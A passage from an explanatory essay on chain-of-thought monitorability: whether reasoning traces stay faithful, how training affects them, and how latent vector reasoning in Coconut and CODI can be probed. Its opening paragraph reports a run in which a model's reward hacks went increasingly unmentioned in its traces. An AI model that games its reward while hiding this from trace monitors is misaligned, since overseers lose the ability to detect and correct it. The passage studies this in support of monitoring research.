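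Training can also remove information from a trace without any instruction to do so. Cheng quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run where training put direct pressure on the content of the trace. The researchers looked at reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words about hacking in the traces fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the trace, the rate at which the model mentioned hacks stayed about the same, so the pressure on the text probably caused the change. When a trace doesn't mention a hack, it has no sentence about the hack for a person to edit.

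Training can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a method that trains a model to keep as much information as possible about its output in its trace. The method largely restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made less monitorable. In ordinary models, it improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. It also made consequential reasoning more common, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to edit traces. But a post-hoc trace can also predict an answer very well, so better prediction alone would not show that changing a premise changes the conclusion.

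### When the text has to carry the work

The main reason to expect traces to remain informative is that some problems are too hard to solve without them. This follows from Korbak and colleagues' argument that a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the text. Better pretraining and looping let a model complete longer chains without text, but a limit remains as long as the model has a finite number of steps per token.

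The editing experiments fit this argument, since models followed a corrupted step much more often on hard problems than on easy ones. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor.

The argument applies more strongly to some traces than to others. A model that spends hours on a research problem probably still needs its text, even if it can do 40 minutes' worth of competition mathematics without it. Most advice of the kind the household wants takes far less reasoning. When the text is necessary, it only has to contain what the model needs to read back. It can leave out the remark that led to the assumed mileage, because the remark has already had its effect. Korbak and colleagues' argument would also hold if a model wrote its intermediate results in a form that people can't follow.

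Text can matter even on easy questions if the model's assumption varies between rollouts. Suppose that, after the same preceding text, the model assumes 15,000 km in half its rollouts and 10,000 km in the other half. Its internal activity is the same in every rollout until the software draws a token, so that token is the only record of which figure came up. If the advice differs between the two groups, the difference must have passed through the text the model wrote from that point on. This reasoning doesn't apply if the model always assumes 15,000 km, because the figure could already be present in its internal activity before the model writes it down.

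### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some experimental models don't write out their intermediate steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines two such designs, Coconut and CODI. In Coconut, the model feeds its final internal state, a long list of numbers called a vector, back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. CODI trains a model to match the internal states of a teacher that reasons in words. After a fixed number of these unwritten steps, the model writes its answer.

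A user has no sentence to edit here, but researchers can still intervene. Li and colleagues used models with six steps and set the state at one step to zero:

do(hₜ ← 0)

Here hₜ is the state at step t. The model then computed the remaining steps from the altered state, and the researchers counted how often its answer changed. On school mathematics, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers, or more, depending on the step. On common-sense questions, the figure was mostly below 10%. Edits to written traces show a similar difference.

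The researchers also stopped the models early and made them answer from the state they had reached. Within the first few steps, the models could already answer most of the common-sense questions they were able to solve, but on mathematics, several models kept improving up to the sixth step.

Li and colleagues changed one reasoning step and used the KL divergence to measure how much this shifted the answer the model would give from each later step. The change mostly affected the next step in comparison models trained to reason in words, but its effect often skipped several steps in models that reason in vectors. A person checking a written trace can usually follow an assumption from line to line, but would miss many of the links between vectors that way. All the models were small, with at most four billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

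Setting a state to zero is closer to deleting a step than to changing a premise. In the car example, deleting the mileage line had little effect because the model supplied another figure, and a vector model might similarly rebuild the lost information in later steps. To test the effect of the mileage, a researcher would need to replace the vector that represents 15,000 km with one that represents 10,000 km. They could get that vector by running the model on a question that states 10,000 km and copying the state from the same step. The copied state may also carry other information, and it may not change the answer as intended. When Brauer and colleagues copied activity between two systems of equations, the answer sometimes changed but rarely became the other system's answer.
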